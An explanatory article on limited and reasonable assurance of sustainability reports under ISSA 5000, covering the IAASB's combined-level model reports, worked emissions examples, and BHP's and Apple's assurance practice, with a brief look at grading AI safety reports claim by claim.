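# Mixed assurance levels within one sustainability report, and whether AI safety reports could grade assurance claim by claim

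## What limited and reasonable assurance mean

A sustainability report describes a company's environmental and social record, such as its greenhouse gas emissions and worker injuries. Many companies hire an outside firm to check some or all of the report and publish a conclusion on it. Accountants call this work an assurance engagement. It has two levels, limited and reasonable, and one engagement may combine both. AI developers now publish safety reports that mix test scores with broad judgements about risk, which raises the question of whether an outside reviewer could assign a separate level of assurance to each claim. The answer depends partly on what the two levels mean in accounting.

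The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) sets the main international rules, and its general standard for sustainability assurance is ISSA 5000. National bodies reissue it for their own members, as the Malaysian Institute of Accountants did in *ISSA 5000 General Requirements for Sustainability Assurance Engagements* (2025). The IAASB's *Understanding the International Standard on Sustainability Assurance 5000* lists 24 jurisdictions that had adopted the standard or a local equivalent by September 2026. In most of them it applies only to reporting periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026, so many published assurance reports still follow older standards, which use the same two levels.

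### The parties and their tools

An assurance engagement has three parties. The company measures something about itself and reports the result. The practitioner, who need not be an accountant, gathers evidence about that result and publishes a conclusion. The users, who rely on the report, include investors, lenders, employees, customers, regulators and local communities. Under the IAASB's *International Standard on Sustainability Assurance (ISSA) 5000 Implementation Guide* (2025), work with no users beyond the company itself does not count as assurance. Management usually hires the practitioner, who must follow an ethics code that includes rules on independence.

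The IAASB's *ISSA 5000 Sustainability Assurance Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) describes an audit as the kind of assurance engagement that deals with financial statements or other historical financial information. People often call other kinds of assurance auditing too.

A practitioner can check a figure only against the rules for producing it, which are called the criteria. For emissions from electricity, the criteria specify which sites the company counts and which emission factor it uses, meaning how many kilograms of carbon dioxide it assumes for each kilowatt-hour. The Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a widely used set of criteria, has two methods. One uses the average generating mix of the local grid and the other uses the company's own supply contracts, so the same electricity can give very different totals. A misstatement is a difference, including an omission, between what the company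 reported and what it would have reported if it had applied the criteria correctly. According to the Malaysian Institute of Accountants text, criteria that are unsuitable for reasonable assurance are also unsuitable for limited assurance, so moving to the lower level doesn't solve the problem.

Practitioners look for material misstatements, those that could reasonably be expected to influence users' decisions. For a number, the practitioner may set the threshold as a percentage of the reported figure. For text, materiality is a matter of judgement, and even a misleading tone can be material. The threshold is the same for limited and reasonable assurance because it depends on what users need to know. However, a practitioner giving limited assurance does less work and so runs a greater risk of missing a material misstatement.

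A practitioner gathers evidence, for example by asking a manager how the company arrived at a figure, inspecting an invoice, redoing a calculation or writing to an outside party for confirmation. Both the quantity and quality of evidence matter, and a large amount of weak evidence may not make up for a lack of good evidence.

### The two levels

Engagement risk separates the levels. It is the risk that the practitioner gives a clean conclusion on information that is materially misstated. Australia's standard-setter, the AUASB, divides it into three components:

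- inherent risk: how prone the figure is to material error before any controls;
- control risk: the risk that the company's own controls fail to prevent or correct the error;
- detection risk: the risk that the practitioner's procedures miss it as well.

The practitioner directly influences only detection risk. Auditors sometimes multiply the components as if they were probabilities. In an invented example, inherent risk is 50 percent and control risk is 40 percent, so a material error reaches the practitioner one time in five. Procedures that miss a quarter of such errors leave an engagement risk of 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.25, or 5 percent. Lighter procedures that miss three quarters of them leave 15 percent. In the IAASB's view, however, nobody can ordinarily quantify the level of assurance.

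In a reasonable assurance engagement, the practitioner reduces engagement risk to an acceptably low level and gives a positive opinion that the information "is prepared or fairly presented, in all material respects", in accordance with the criteria. In a limited assurance engagement, the practitioner does less work, accepts more remaining risk and gives a conclusion in negative form. In the wording of the IAASB's guide, "nothing has come to the practitioner's attention that causes them to believe" that the company departed from the criteria in any material respect. A practitioner could truthfully write that sentence after a hard search or a fairly light one. Every limited assurance report must therefore state that the assurance is "substantially lower" than in a reasonable assurance engagement.

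Limited assurance covers a range. At the bottom, the work need only be likely to raise users' confidence to a degree that is "clearly more than inconsequential". At the top, it stops just short of reasonable assurance. The IAASB sets no minimum amount of testing, but the practitioner still needs enough evidence to support the conclusion. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants edition lists factors that help fix a point in the range, including common practice, the harm to users from a wrong conclusion, and users' expectation of a quick and cheap answer. If a wrong conclusion would do enough harm, reasonable assurance may be the only meaningful level. Two limited assurance reports can therefore carry the same heading after very different amounts of work. To tell them apart, a reader has to check the summary of work performed, which every limited assurance report must contain.

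Reasonable assurance falls short of certainty. Practitioners test selected items, and most of the evidence they find is persuasive rather than conclusive. Managers can override controls that otherwise work well. Fraud is harder to detect than error because the people responsible may forge documents or collude. Practitioners can examine whether a forecast's assumptions give it a reasonable basis, but they can't determine whether it will come true.

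The contract usually sets the level of assurance, but sometimes the law does, as in the European Union, where the Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive requires limited assurance. A company that has agreed to reasonable assurance can't switch to limited assurance just because evidence is missing. The IAASB gives this as an example of an unjustified change of terms. Limited assurance takes less evidence, but the evidence still has to exist and be accessible, because the practitioner may need it if something looks wrong.

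### Scope 1, 2 and 3 emissions

Greenhouse gas emissions are usually the candidates for reasonable assurance, the higher level. Companies report them in three groups, which differ in where the records are kept.

Scope 1 emissions come directly from things the company owns or controls, such as boilers, furnaces and vehicles. The company can calculate them from its own fuel records, which a practitioner can compare with delivery notes, odometer readings or a laboratory analysis of the coal. Scope 2 emissions come from generating the energy the company buys, mostly electricity. The supplier's invoices and the meters provide evidence that does not come entirely from the company.

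Scope 3 emissions are all other emissions in the company's value chain, such as those from a supplier's factory, a haulier's lorries or the fuel that customers burn in the product. Other organisations hold most of the records of these emissions and may not share them. If the company has made a reasonable effort to get the real data, the criteria may allow it to use sector averages instead. The practitioner still needs sufficient evidence, but in some cases can do little more than evaluate whether the company followed the criteria and whether the estimate is reasonable. These checks can establish that the company applied the average correctly, but not how much the supplier emitted.

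### One electricity figure at both levels

A hypothetical company with 40 sites reports 80,000 tonnes of Scope 2 emissions. It recorded purchases of 200 million kilowatt-hours over the year, and all its sites draw on one grid with an emission factor of 0.4 kilograms per kilowatt-hour. The records should contain 480 monthly invoices. The practitioner sets materiality at 5 percent, or 4,000 tonnes. These numbers and those in the table are illustrative. ISSA 5000 sets no fixed percentages or sample sizes, and its examples of materiality thresholds use "x%" and "y%".

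| Step | Limited assurance | Reasonable assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Reported total | Reconciles it with the company's records | Does the same |
| Controls | Asks staff how invoices become the reported total | Also inspects how the main controls work and evaluates their design |
| Emission factor | Compares it with the official publication | Does the same, and considers whether it suits every site |
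| Calculation | Recalculates the group total from the site totals | Also recalculates site totals from the invoices |
| Invoices | Inspects 20 | Samples 120 |
| Sites | Visits 2 | Visits 10 and reads the meters |
| Comparison | Compares each region's annual use with last year's | Predicts each site's monthly use from its production |
| Outside evidence | Seeks little or none | Considers asking the electricity supplier to confirm the quantities |
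| Late adjustments | Asks management about material ones | Gathers evidence about them and tests whether they were appropriate |

Suppose five months of invoices from one large plant never reached head office. The invoices cover 12.5 million kilowatt-hours, so the company has left out 5,000 tonnes of emissions, which is above the threshold. The plant's region appears to have used 67.5 million kilowatt-hours, down about 16 percent from 80 million the year before. The practitioner asks why at either level of assurance, and the regional manager answers that the plant cut a shift.

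In the limited assurance engagement, the practitioner considers this answer and decides whether it calls for more work. If it fits everything else the practitioner knows, the practitioner can stop there, and the error stays in the report. In the reasonable assurance engagement, the practitioner has to obtain evidence for the answer. The plant's production records show no cut, so the practitioner looks for another cause and finds the missing invoices.

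Professional scepticism applies to both limited and reasonable assurance, so a practitioner shouldn't simply accept what management says at either level. The IAASB gives the example of a maker of tinned and dry food that says its emissions fell because it produced less during a lockdown. A member of the practitioner's team reasons that demand for such food would have risen and suggests checking the sales records before anyone goes back to management, and it turns out that sales had risen.

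If a practitioner giving limited assurance has cause to believe that a figure may be materially wrong, they have to do more work until it is clear either that a material misstatement is unlikely or that there is one. The work on that figure may end up as deep as it would be for reasonable assurance. The two levels differ mainly in how hard the practitioner searches before anything looks wrong.

### Coverage, level and conclusion

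The statement "Our sustainability report has been assured" does not specify what the practitioner covered, how thoroughly they checked it, or what they concluded.

Coverage comes first because the other two apply only to the items covered. The company in the example might have its Scope 2 figure checked and leave Scope 3 out. The practitioner would still read the rest of the report for material inconsistencies, but would give no assurance on it. A company could also choose the covered items to make itself look good. One of the warning signs in the Malaysian Institute of Accountants text is an engagement that covers the information users will see as positive and leaves out the missed targets.

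The level of assurance describes how much confidence the practitioner's work supports, and it applies only to the information the engagement covers. It does not depend on whether the conclusion is favorable. Either level can end in a clean conclusion or in one of three modified ones. A qualified conclusion is clean except for a stated matter. An adverse conclusion means that the information has material and pervasive misstatements. In a disclaimer, the practitioner gives no conclusion, typically because the evidence was not available.

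Suppose the practitioner in the example finds the missing 5,000 tonnes and the company refuses to correct its figure. The practitioner would then issue a reasonable assurance report with a qualified or adverse opinion, which would give readers strong grounds for thinking the number is wrong. Someone who saw only the words "reasonable assurance" in a summary would think the number was right. Even with a clean opinion, readers would not know whether 80,000 tonnes is a lot for a company of that size, because the practitioner checks the figure against the criteria and does not judge the company's performance.

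## The international standard's model report with two levels

Under ISSA 5000, one practitioner can give reasonable assurance on some parts of a sustainability report and limited assurance on others, and publish both conclusions in one document. Two model reports show how to do this. Illustration 3 is in an appendix to the standard, which the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *International Standard on Sustainability Assurance 5000* (2025) reproduces. Illustration E is one of eight further models in the IAASB's *Sustainability Assurance Illustrative Reports* (2025), which the IAASB's staff issued in November 2025 as non-binding guidance. The staff expect practitioners to adapt the wording to each case. Illustration E is fuller than Illustration 3 and closer to what a listed company would publish.

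### Illustration E

The imaginary ABC Company is listed on a stock exchange. It follows the IFRS Sustainability Disclosure Standards, issued by the International Sustainability Standards Board, and includes its sustainability report in its annual report. The practitioner gives reasonable assurance on all the climate information in the sustainability report and limited assurance on everything else in it.

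The practitioner's report is titled "Independent Practitioner's Reasonable and Limited Assurance Report on ABC Company's Sustainability Report". The conclusions come first. Under the heading "Reasonable Assurance Opinion", the practitioner identifies the pages labelled "Climate-related Disclosures" and gives a positive opinion on them. Under "Limited Assurance Conclusion", the practitioner gives a negative-form conclusion on the "Other Sustainability Disclosures", defined as the rest of the sustainability report. This definition ensures that every disclosure is in one group or the other, provided the company has labelled its climate pages clearly.

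After the two conclusions, most of the document serves both levels at once.

| Section of the assurance report | Arrangement in Illustration E |
|---|---|
| Opinion and conclusion | Separate, each under its own heading |
| Basis for the opinion and conclusion | Shared |
| Emphasis of matter (doubt about the company's survival) | Shared; neither conclusion changes because of it |
| Last year's figures | Shared paragraph that gives the level for each group |
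| Other information in the annual report | Shared; no assurance |
| Management's responsibilities | Shared |
| Inherent limitations | Shared, but both items concern climate |
| Practitioner's responsibilities | Shared opening, then a separate list for each level |
| Summary of work performed | Limited assurance only |

In the shared basis section, the practitioner names ISSA 5000, confirms its independence and states that it has enough evidence for both the opinion and the conclusion. The section also includes the required warning that limited assurance is substantially lower than reasonable assurance. Because this report contains both levels, readers can compare the work done for each, which they can't do in a report with only one level.

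The lists of the practitioner's responsibilities are nearly identical. The main difference is that the practitioner assesses the risks of material misstatement "at the assertion level" for the climate disclosures and "at the disclosure level" for the others. An assertion is a claim the company makes, openly or by implication, when it publishes a disclosure. A company that publishes a Scope 2 total of 80,000 tonnes implies that the total includes all its electricity purchases, that the quantities are right and that the purchases belong to the year in question. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner considers how each of these claims could be false and plans work in response. For limited assurance, the practitioner considers how the total as a whole could be materially wrong.

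In the earlier electricity example, the missing invoices made the first claim false, because the total did not include all the purchases. A practitioner who had considered that claim separately would probably have planned to test it, such as by checking that head office held an invoice for every site and month. One who had considered only the total might have spent the same hours recalculating the invoices that were already there.

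For limited assurance, the practitioner also learns less about the company's systems. Inquiry is enough, and the practitioner needs to understand only the results of the company's own risk assessment and monitoring. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner has to understand how those processes work and evaluate whether they suit the company and whether management has created a culture of honesty. In a combined engagement, the same staff and software may produce both the climate and injury figures, so the deeper work on climate can expose a weakness that affects both. The practitioner can't then ignore that weakness when examining the injury figures, because anything that suggests a material misstatement requires more work at either level.

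### Scope 3 and strategy at the higher level

Illustration E gives climate disclosures the higher level of assurance and everything else limited assurance, regardless of how firm the numbers are. The higher level therefore covers Scope 3 emissions, which depend partly on estimates about other companies, and the company's climate strategy, which depends on assumptions about the future. A simple count of employees, if it appears among the other disclosures, gets only limited assurance.

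The practitioner deals with the uncertainty in a separate section headed "Inherent Limitations in Preparing the Sustainability Information". There, the practitioner first warns readers that the strategy uses hypothetical assumptions about events and management actions that may never happen. The second warning is that the Scope 3 estimates are highly uncertain, and that two companies may get different results because the IFRS standards allow more than one method. For some requirements, those standards also let a company rely on information it can get without undue cost or effort. The IAASB's staff suggest that the practitioner may mention this if it has made the figures less precise.

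The heading refers to limitations "in preparing" the information because the difficulties are management's. A practitioner who describes them must not imply that they reduce the practitioner's duty to gather enough evidence. Reasonable assurance on a Scope 3 estimate thus means that the practitioner has thoroughly checked whether the company followed the criteria, including in its disclosures about the uncertainty. The true emissions may still differ considerably from the estimate.

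This separates how precisely something can be measured from how thoroughly the practitioner has checked the company's account of it. An uncertain claim can receive the higher level if suitable criteria exist and the practitioner can get the evidence. But Illustration E assumes the practitioner has already obtained that evidence, so it shows how to write such an opinion and doesn't show that many practitioners could give one. Companies usually divide the levels differently and reserve the higher one for Scope 1 and 2 emissions.

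### Selected disclosures in Illustration 3

Illustration 3 concerns an unlisted company that reports under an unnamed national law. The practitioner sorts selected disclosures into "Information RA", for reasonable assurance, and "Information LA", for limited assurance. The rest of the sustainability report gets no assurance.

The reader therefore has to distinguish three kinds of disclosure, so the wording has to be more precise than in Illustration E. According to a footnote, the practitioner should specifically identify the disclosures in each group and state where they appear. For example, the company could tag individual disclosures in its report, or the practitioner could list them in an appendix.

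The emphasis of matter paragraph in Illustration 3 also applies to only one group. The practitioner draws attention to something in Information LA and confirms that it does not change the limited assurance conclusion. The equivalent paragraph in Illustration E refers to both groups, because doubt about the company's survival could affect assumptions anywhere in the report.

Illustration 3 comes closer than Illustration E to grading a document claim by claim. Its tags let the practitioner give two figures on the same page different assurance levels, but the reader has to look up each one. Illustration E sorts claims by topic, which is simpler to explain but puts very different kinds of claim under one label.

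### The rules on separating the levels

Both models follow paragraph 190 of ISSA 5000, which lists what every assurance report must contain. Under paragraph 190(c)(iii), the practitioner must identify the level of assurance, including any "different levels of assurance for different parts" of the information. The title must also make clear that the engagement combined the two levels. If the practitioner modifies one of the conclusions, the headings must show which one. For example, a company could receive a clean opinion on climate and a qualified conclusion on everything else.

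Paragraph A542, which is explanatory material, lets the practitioner write the common elements once but requires a clear separation of the elements that belong to each level. The text reproduced by the Malaysian Institute of Accountants states that clear identification of the information at each level "may aid users' understanding". The IAASB's Implementation Guide is firmer, stating in paragraph 498 that clear identification "is needed" and suggesting tags, headings or a list of the specific disclosures. Paragraph 52 of the Guide states that it is important for everyone involved, especially users, to understand which information received which level.

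The practitioner may also publish a separate report for each level, which ISSA 5000 neither requires nor forbids. Separate reports would make it harder to mistake one level for the other, but a company could then circulate only the stronger one. A combined report keeps both conclusions in the same document. The standard lets a company mark a figure with an icon only if a written assurance report is readily available to anyone who sees the icon.

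None of these paragraphs limits the number of parts. Paragraph A15 lets the practitioner give separate conclusions on separate aspects of a topic, each in the form that suits its level of assurance. Fifty disclosures could in principle have fifty conclusions, although each would have to give either limited or reasonable assurance.

### When a company may ask for a mix

Paragraph 51 of the Implementation Guide allows different assurance levels for different topics, or for different aspects of one topic. The reason may be a law, common practice, or the nature of the information and the criteria. Before taking on the work, the practitioner decides whether the requested mix is acceptable.

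Paragraph 80 of the standard requires an engagement to have a "rational purpose", which means, among other things, that it will be useful as a whole and will not mislead users. For a combined engagement, paragraph A208 suggests that the practitioner consider whether there is "sufficient justification for the different levels of assurance", but it gives no examples. If a law requires the engagement, the practitioner may normally presume that it has a rational purpose.

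ISSA 5000 gives more guidance on which items the engagement covers. It allows a company to leave out areas where its reporting processes are still immature. Besides the flattering selection described earlier, its warning signs include leaving out a significant factory, information that the company could readily measure, or information that matters to users' decisions. The practitioner can also look at which figures management uses to run the business. If managers don't use a figure, the company may have chosen it because it is easy to check or makes the company look good.

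The Implementation Guide gives the example of a mining company that reports on the United Nations Sustainable Development Goals but omits the goals on poverty, hunger and life below water. A practitioner who didn't know that mining can contaminate water might accept the omission, so the Guide suggests putting someone who knows the industry on the team. If the practitioner finds the scope inappropriate and the company won't change it, the practitioner must refuse the engagement unless the law requires them to accept it. Once the work has begun, avoiding a modified conclusion is not a good reason for the company to remove an item.

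These safeguards work better against leaving bad news out than against giving it a lower level of assurance. Suppose a company asks for reasonable assurance on its falling emissions and limited assurance on its rising injuries. Both figures are in scope, so the warning signs about omissions do not apply. The practitioner would have to rely on the brief mention of sufficient justification and the general rule against misleading engagements. The company could often give a plausible reason, such as having kept emissions records for longer. Readers can't easily judge that reason, because paragraph 190 does not require the practitioner to publish it, and neither model report includes one.

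### Why the lighter work can look heavier

In both models, the practitioner summarises the work done for limited assurance but not for reasonable assurance. A combined report may therefore contain a long list of procedures for the injury figures and only a few general sentences about the emissions figures.

If a combined report covered the earlier electricity figure at the higher level and water use at the lower, the reader might learn about the two site visits for water but not the ten for electricity.

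ISSA 5000 calls for a list of procedures only with a limited assurance conclusion, because the work behind that conclusion varies. A list would add little to a reasonable assurance opinion, which always rests on enough work to make the risk acceptably low. Paragraph A565L acknowledges that the list may make the limited assurance work look more comprehensive than the reasonable assurance work, and suggests that the practitioner explain the difference between the levels.

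The IAASB's staff suggest wording in which the practitioner explains that the report describes the limited assurance work at greater length because limited assurance can cover a range. The staff put this wording in their notes but not in Illustration E itself. A practitioner who copied the model without reading the notes would include the required warning that limited assurance is lower than reasonable assurance, but omit this explanation.

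Practitioners can also describe what they did not do. In one of the IAASB's sample summaries, the practitioner reports evaluating the company's methods for making estimates but not testing the underlying data or developing separate estimates. In another, the practitioner says they did not evaluate the design of particular controls or test whether those controls worked. Such statements correct the misleading impression more directly than a general remark about ranges, because they show the reader specific gaps. A complete list may be impossible, since the two levels differ in the kind and timing of procedures as well as the number. Experiments could test whether readers take in any of this wording.

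### When last year's figure had a different level

Sustainability reports usually show last year's figures beside this year's. The practitioner's conclusion often covers only the current year, but they still check whether the older figures match those published before and whether the company calculated both years' figures the same way.

When this year's conclusion does not refer to the older figures, paragraph 210(a) requires a separate "Other Matter" paragraph if those figures had assurance at a different level or if last year's engagement covered different information. The practitioner must state the difference in that paragraph. If the older figures had no assurance, paragraph 209 requires the practitioner to disclose that.

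In Illustration E, the climate disclosures had reasonable assurance and the other disclosures had limited assurance in both years, so neither level changed. A different firm did last year's work, so the practitioner follows paragraph 210(b) and reports that fact, the earlier conclusions and their date. The staff use Illustrations A and B for paragraph 210(a). In Illustration A, last year's engagement covered only climate-related risks and opportunities, while this year's covers the whole report.

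A change in assurance level can distort a trend. Suppose a company's true Scope 2 emissions are 85,000 tonnes in both years. In the first year, it loses the invoices for 5,000 tonnes, reports 80,000 and receives a clean limited assurance conclusion. In the second year, it moves to reasonable assurance, the practitioner finds a similar gap, and the company corrects its figure to 85,000. Reported emissions rise by about 6 percent, although actual emissions did not change.

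The paragraph on the change of level would alert careful readers, but it would not tell them how large the effect was. After finding the gap, the practitioner may realise that last year's figure could have the same problem, and must then discuss it with management and investigate. If last year's figure is materially misstated and the company does not restate it, the practitioner must describe the problem in the assurance report. The false rise would therefore go without comment only if nobody connected the gap to last year's figure.

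### A ratio with inputs at two levels

Companies often publish an emissions intensity, which is their emissions divided by some measure of activity. Suppose a manufacturer reports 80,000 tonnes of Scope 2 emissions, with reasonable assurance, and 400,000 tonnes of product, with limited assurance. Its intensity is 0.20 tonnes of emissions per tonne of product, but it isn't obvious which level of assurance that ratio should have.

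The rules on combined reports do not settle this, and neither model report contains such a ratio. Paragraph 85(a)(iv) requires the contract to specify which information receives each level. The ratio is a separate disclosure, so the company and the practitioner have to choose a level for it. The closest rule is paragraph 91, which requires a practitioner who uses information that the company produced to evaluate whether it is reliable enough for the practitioner's purposes. That may include gathering evidence that the information is accurate and complete.

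The rest of this paragraph is an inference from that rule and the definitions of the levels. An error in the tonnage makes the ratio wrong even if the emissions are exactly right. If the manufacturer really made 360,000 tonnes, its true intensity is 0.22, 11 percent above the published figure. Testing the emissions thoroughly can't reveal this error. The ratio should therefore receive reasonable assurance only if the practitioner has tested both inputs thoroughly enough for that level.

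The ratio may deserve less confidence than its weaker input. The earlier example used invented engagement risks of 5 percent for reasonable assurance and 15 percent for limited assurance. If the two risks are independent, the chance that the practitioner missed a material error in at least one input is 1 − 0.95 × 0.85, or about 19 percent. This number only illustrates the direction of the effect.

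Errors that are immaterial in each input can also combine into a material error in the ratio. Suppose the practitioner sets a threshold of 5 percent for each input, which is 4,000 tonnes of emissions and 20,000 tonnes of product, and the true values are 83,000 and 385,000. Neither error reaches its threshold, but the true intensity is about 0.216, nearly 8 percent above the published ratio. The practitioner would need to set a threshold for the ratio itself and consider the two errors together. In other cases the errors cancel out. A company that leaves a typical factory out of both inputs may publish the correct ratio from two incorrect totals, but it would still have to correct the totals.

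The simplest solution is to give the ratio limited assurance and label it separately, since readers might otherwise assume that anything about emissions has the higher level. The practitioner could instead do enough extra work on the tonnage to support reasonable assurance on the ratio. A ratio that divides by revenue may be easier to assure, because the financial statement auditor has already checked the revenue. The practitioner can seek to use that work, subject to the standard's rules on relying on another firm.

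Illustration E's way of sorting disclosures could create this problem by accident. An emissions intensity among the climate disclosures would fall under the reasonable assurance opinion, even if the tonnage used to calculate it appeared elsewhere in the report with only limited assurance. The practitioner would have to notice the link and test the tonnage more thoroughly than limited assurance requires. A conclusion about an AI model's overall risk has the same problem on a larger scale, because it may depend on dozens of test results and on judgements about how they fit together.

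### The older standards

Practitioners may use ISSA 5000 before its start date, 15 December 2026. For a company whose year starts in January, the first compulsory year is 2027, so the first compulsory reports should mostly appear in 2028.

Before ISSA 5000, practitioners used ISAE 3000, the IAASB's general standard for assurance on subjects other than historical financial information, and ISAE 3410, which covers greenhouse gas statements. ISSA 5000 is self-contained, so practitioners who follow it do not also have to apply ISAE 3000. In its January 2025 Implementation Guide, the IAASB expected to finish withdrawing ISAE 3410 that year, effective from the date ISSA 5000 replaces it.

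ISAE 3000 still applies to subjects outside sustainability, so an accountant who gave assurance on an AI developer's safety report would probably work under it, unless the report counted as sustainability information. The accountant could model the wording on Illustrations 3 and E, but the detailed rules behind them would not apply directly.

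## Company practice: higher assurance for Scope 1 and 2 emissions than for the rest

Companies that pay for both limited and reasonable assurance usually reserve reasonable assurance for Scope 1 and 2 emissions, a much narrower group than the climate disclosures in the IAASB's fuller model report. The mining company BHP does this, using one practitioner for both levels. Apple instead publishes certificates from several verifiers.

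### BHP: one practitioner, two levels

BHP's *Annual Report 2026* (2026) covers the year to 30 June 2026 and includes the company's first Sustainability Report under Australia's new climate reporting law. The accounting firm Ernst & Young (EY) checked the Sustainability Report, and its assurance report is on pages 93 to 95. EY followed ASSA 5000, which is Australia's edition of ISSA 5000, and ASSA 5010, which sets the timetable for assurance under that law.

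EY calls reasonable assurance an "audit" and limited assurance a "review". It gives one audit opinion and two review conclusions.

| Information | Location | Level | Main criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope 1 and 2 emissions | Sustainability Report (pages 55 to 92) and two tabs of a spreadsheet | Reasonable | AASB S2, the Australian climate disclosure standard |
| Rest of the Sustainability Report, including Scope 3 emissions, climate risks and scenarios | Pages 55 to 92 | Limited | AASB S2 and the Corporations Act |
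| Safety, workforce, communities, Indigenous peoples and nature | Pages 5 and 42 to 54, and the spreadsheet | Limited | BHP's own published criteria and those of a mining industry body |
| Water totals for the whole group | Pages 50 to 52, and the spreadsheet | Limited | The same industry body's water guide |
| Rest of the annual report | Other pages | None in this engagement | None |

In the audit opinion, EY states that the Scope 1 and 2 information "is prepared, in all material respects, in accordance with" the law. For the rest of the Sustainability Report, EY writes that it has "not become aware of any matter" that makes it believe the report does not comply.

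BHP reports 9.4 million tonnes of emissions for Scopes 1 and 2 together and 429.0 million tonnes for Scope 3, most of which comes from customers turning its iron ore and coal into steel. EY's reasonable assurance, the higher level, covers only Scopes 1 and 2, or about 2 percent of the reported tonnes. Describing BHP's emissions as audited by EY would therefore be inaccurate for the other 98 percent.

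EY arranges its report differently from the IAASB's models. The title, "Independent auditor's report to the members of BHP Group Limited", mentions neither level, and EY explains the combination in the opening paragraph. It puts a limited assurance conclusion before the reasonable assurance opinion. Like the models, however, EY's report describes only the limited assurance work. It lists 13 procedures for the two reviews, such as interviewing staff and reading committee minutes, but none for the audit, so readers can't tell how many mines EY visited or whether it tested any fuel meters.

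The split predates the new law. In its emissions methodology for the previous year, BHP (2025) reported that EY was giving reasonable assurance on Scopes 1 and 2 and limited assurance on Scope 3. EY also gave only limited assurance on BHP's energy consumption. Yet BHP calculates most of its Scope 1 and 2 emissions from the fuel and electricity it uses, so EY would have had to test those quantities thoroughly to support its opinion on the emissions. A limited assurance label thus indicates how much the practitioner was willing to conclude about a figure, and the practitioner may know more about the underlying data than the label suggests.

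### From the figure to the conclusion

Scope 1 and Scope 3 emissions appear in the same table on page 77 of BHP's report. The table's four footnotes cover rounding, a joint venture, a corrected error and a change of boundary. None mentions assurance, and no symbol beside a figure indicates its level, so readers have to look for it elsewhere.

| Step | Scope 1: 7.6 million tonnes | Scope 3: 429.0 million tonnes |
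|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find the figure on page 77 | Find the figure on page 77 |
| 2 | Look up the auditor's report in the contents on page 1 | Do the same |
| 3 | On page 93, find the audit opinion on Scopes 1 and 2 | On page 93, find the review conclusion that excludes Scopes 1 and 2, and infer that it includes Scope 3 |
| 4 | Read the table heading "Reasonable assurance scope" below the opinion | Turn to page 94 to learn that a review gives limited assurance |

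Both routes take four steps, but the Scope 3 route is harder because EY doesn't name Scope 3 in the conclusion that covers it, so the reader has to work out that it belongs to the remainder.

The combined Scope 1 and 2 total of 9.4 million tonnes also appears on page 52, outside the Sustainability Report, and its assurance level there is unclear. EY's opening paragraph excludes Scopes 1 and 2 from the reviews, while the audit opinion lists the audited figures as appearing only on pages 55 to 92 and in the spreadsheet tabs. On a literal reading, neither conclusion covers the number on page 52. This does little harm, since the same number appears on page 77. But anyone who grades a document claim by claim has to decide whether an assurance level applies to a claim wherever it appears or only on a particular page.

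The trend raises a similar problem, because BHP publishes two versions of it. In the table on page 77, Scope 1 and 2 emissions rose 8 percent, from 8.7 to 9.4 million tonnes. To measure progress towards its target, BHP recalculates earlier years using its current methods and set of mines. On that basis, the previous year's total was 9.3 million tonnes and the rise was 1 percent. BHP also uses the recalculated figures for its headline claim that emissions are 33 percent below their 2020 level.

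BHP says that EY's reasonable assurance in 2025 expressly included progress against the emissions targets. In 2026, EY defines the audited information by paragraph numbers in AASB S2 and lists a spreadsheet tab called "GHG targets and goals" as one of the places where that information appears. A reader would need to open both the standard and the spreadsheet to find out whether the 33 percent claim has the higher level of assurance. BHP also notes that no third party has "validated" its target metrics, which a reader could misread as meaning that nobody has checked the emissions.

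BHP's *2026 Annual Reporting Suite* (2026) offers the spreadsheet as a separate download from the annual report, which contains EY's conclusions. Someone who copies a Scope 3 figure from the spreadsheet into an investment model could easily lose track of its assurance level.

BHP lists the covered information in its assurance report, which is one of the methods the IAASB suggests. If it also put a symbol beside each audited figure, with a note referring to page 93, readers would learn the assurance level on the page where they find the number.

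### Apple: several verifiers and separate certificates

Apple's *2025 Environmental Progress Report* (2025) has its emissions data on page 82, energy on page 86 and resources on page 87. The "Assurance and review statements" are in Appendix C, which starts on page 104 and takes up eight pages.

In *External assurance*, the World Business Council for Sustainable Development (WBCSD), an association of companies, praises Apple's reporting because the certificates show whether each metric has limited or reasonable assurance. The certificates cover greenhouse gas emissions, energy consumption and waste, among other things. WBCSD names five organisations that provided the assurance: Apex, Trinity Consultants, SCS Global Services, the Fraunhofer research institute and EY. They used ISO 14064 and ISO 14001, two standards from the International Organization for Standardization, and the accountants'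 standard ISAE 3000.

To find the assurance level of a Scope 1 figure in the 2025 edition, a reader starts on page 82, uses the contents to find Appendix C, turns to page 104, picks out the certificate that covers Scope 1 and reads the level. That takes five steps, one more than at BHP, because the reader has to choose between certificates. Tracing an energy figure on page 86 takes the same five steps and may lead to a different certificate.

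Separate certificates can be easier to read once the reader has found the right one, since each deals with fewer metrics, but they make it harder to see which metrics nobody checked. EY's report on BHP divides the whole Sustainability Report into two groups, so a reader can work out the assurance level of any figure in it. Each of Apple's certificates describes only that verifier's engagement, so a reader would have to go through all of them to discover that a particular metric was unchecked. If a company adds together figures that two verifiers checked separately, neither certificate covers the total unless one of the verifiers agreed to include it.

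Apple's report also includes other outside statements that readers could confuse with assurance on its figures. Appendix F contains its certification under ISO 14001, which sets requirements for how an organisation manages its environmental effects. The certificate does not confirm any reported number. Appendix D contains carbon-neutral certificates for particular products.

The report also includes a section on Apple's green bonds, which raise money for environmental projects. That section contains an "examination" by EY of how Apple spent the money and an "annual review" by Sustainalytics, a ratings firm. American accountants normally use "examination" for reasonable assurance and "review" for limited assurance, but a ratings firm's review is a different kind of work. ESG Dive (2026) reported that Apple released the report's next edition on 16 April 2026. Apple's *Green Bond Impact Report*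 (2026) in that edition again includes an EY examination, but Sustainable Fitch now does the annual review.

The two companies' reports therefore use three terms between them for the higher level of assurance, "audit", "examination" and "reasonable assurance". A symbol or label beside each figure would help readers only if it used the same term throughout.

### Reasonable assurance under ISO 14064-3

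Verifiers who are not accountants often check emissions under ISO 14064-3. A company can use Part 1 of ISO 14064 to calculate its emissions, Part 2 deals with projects that reduce emissions, and Part 3 contains the rules for checking the result. If a certificate cites "ISO 14064" without a part number, readers may not know whether the verifier means the criteria (Part 1) or the method of checking (Part 3).

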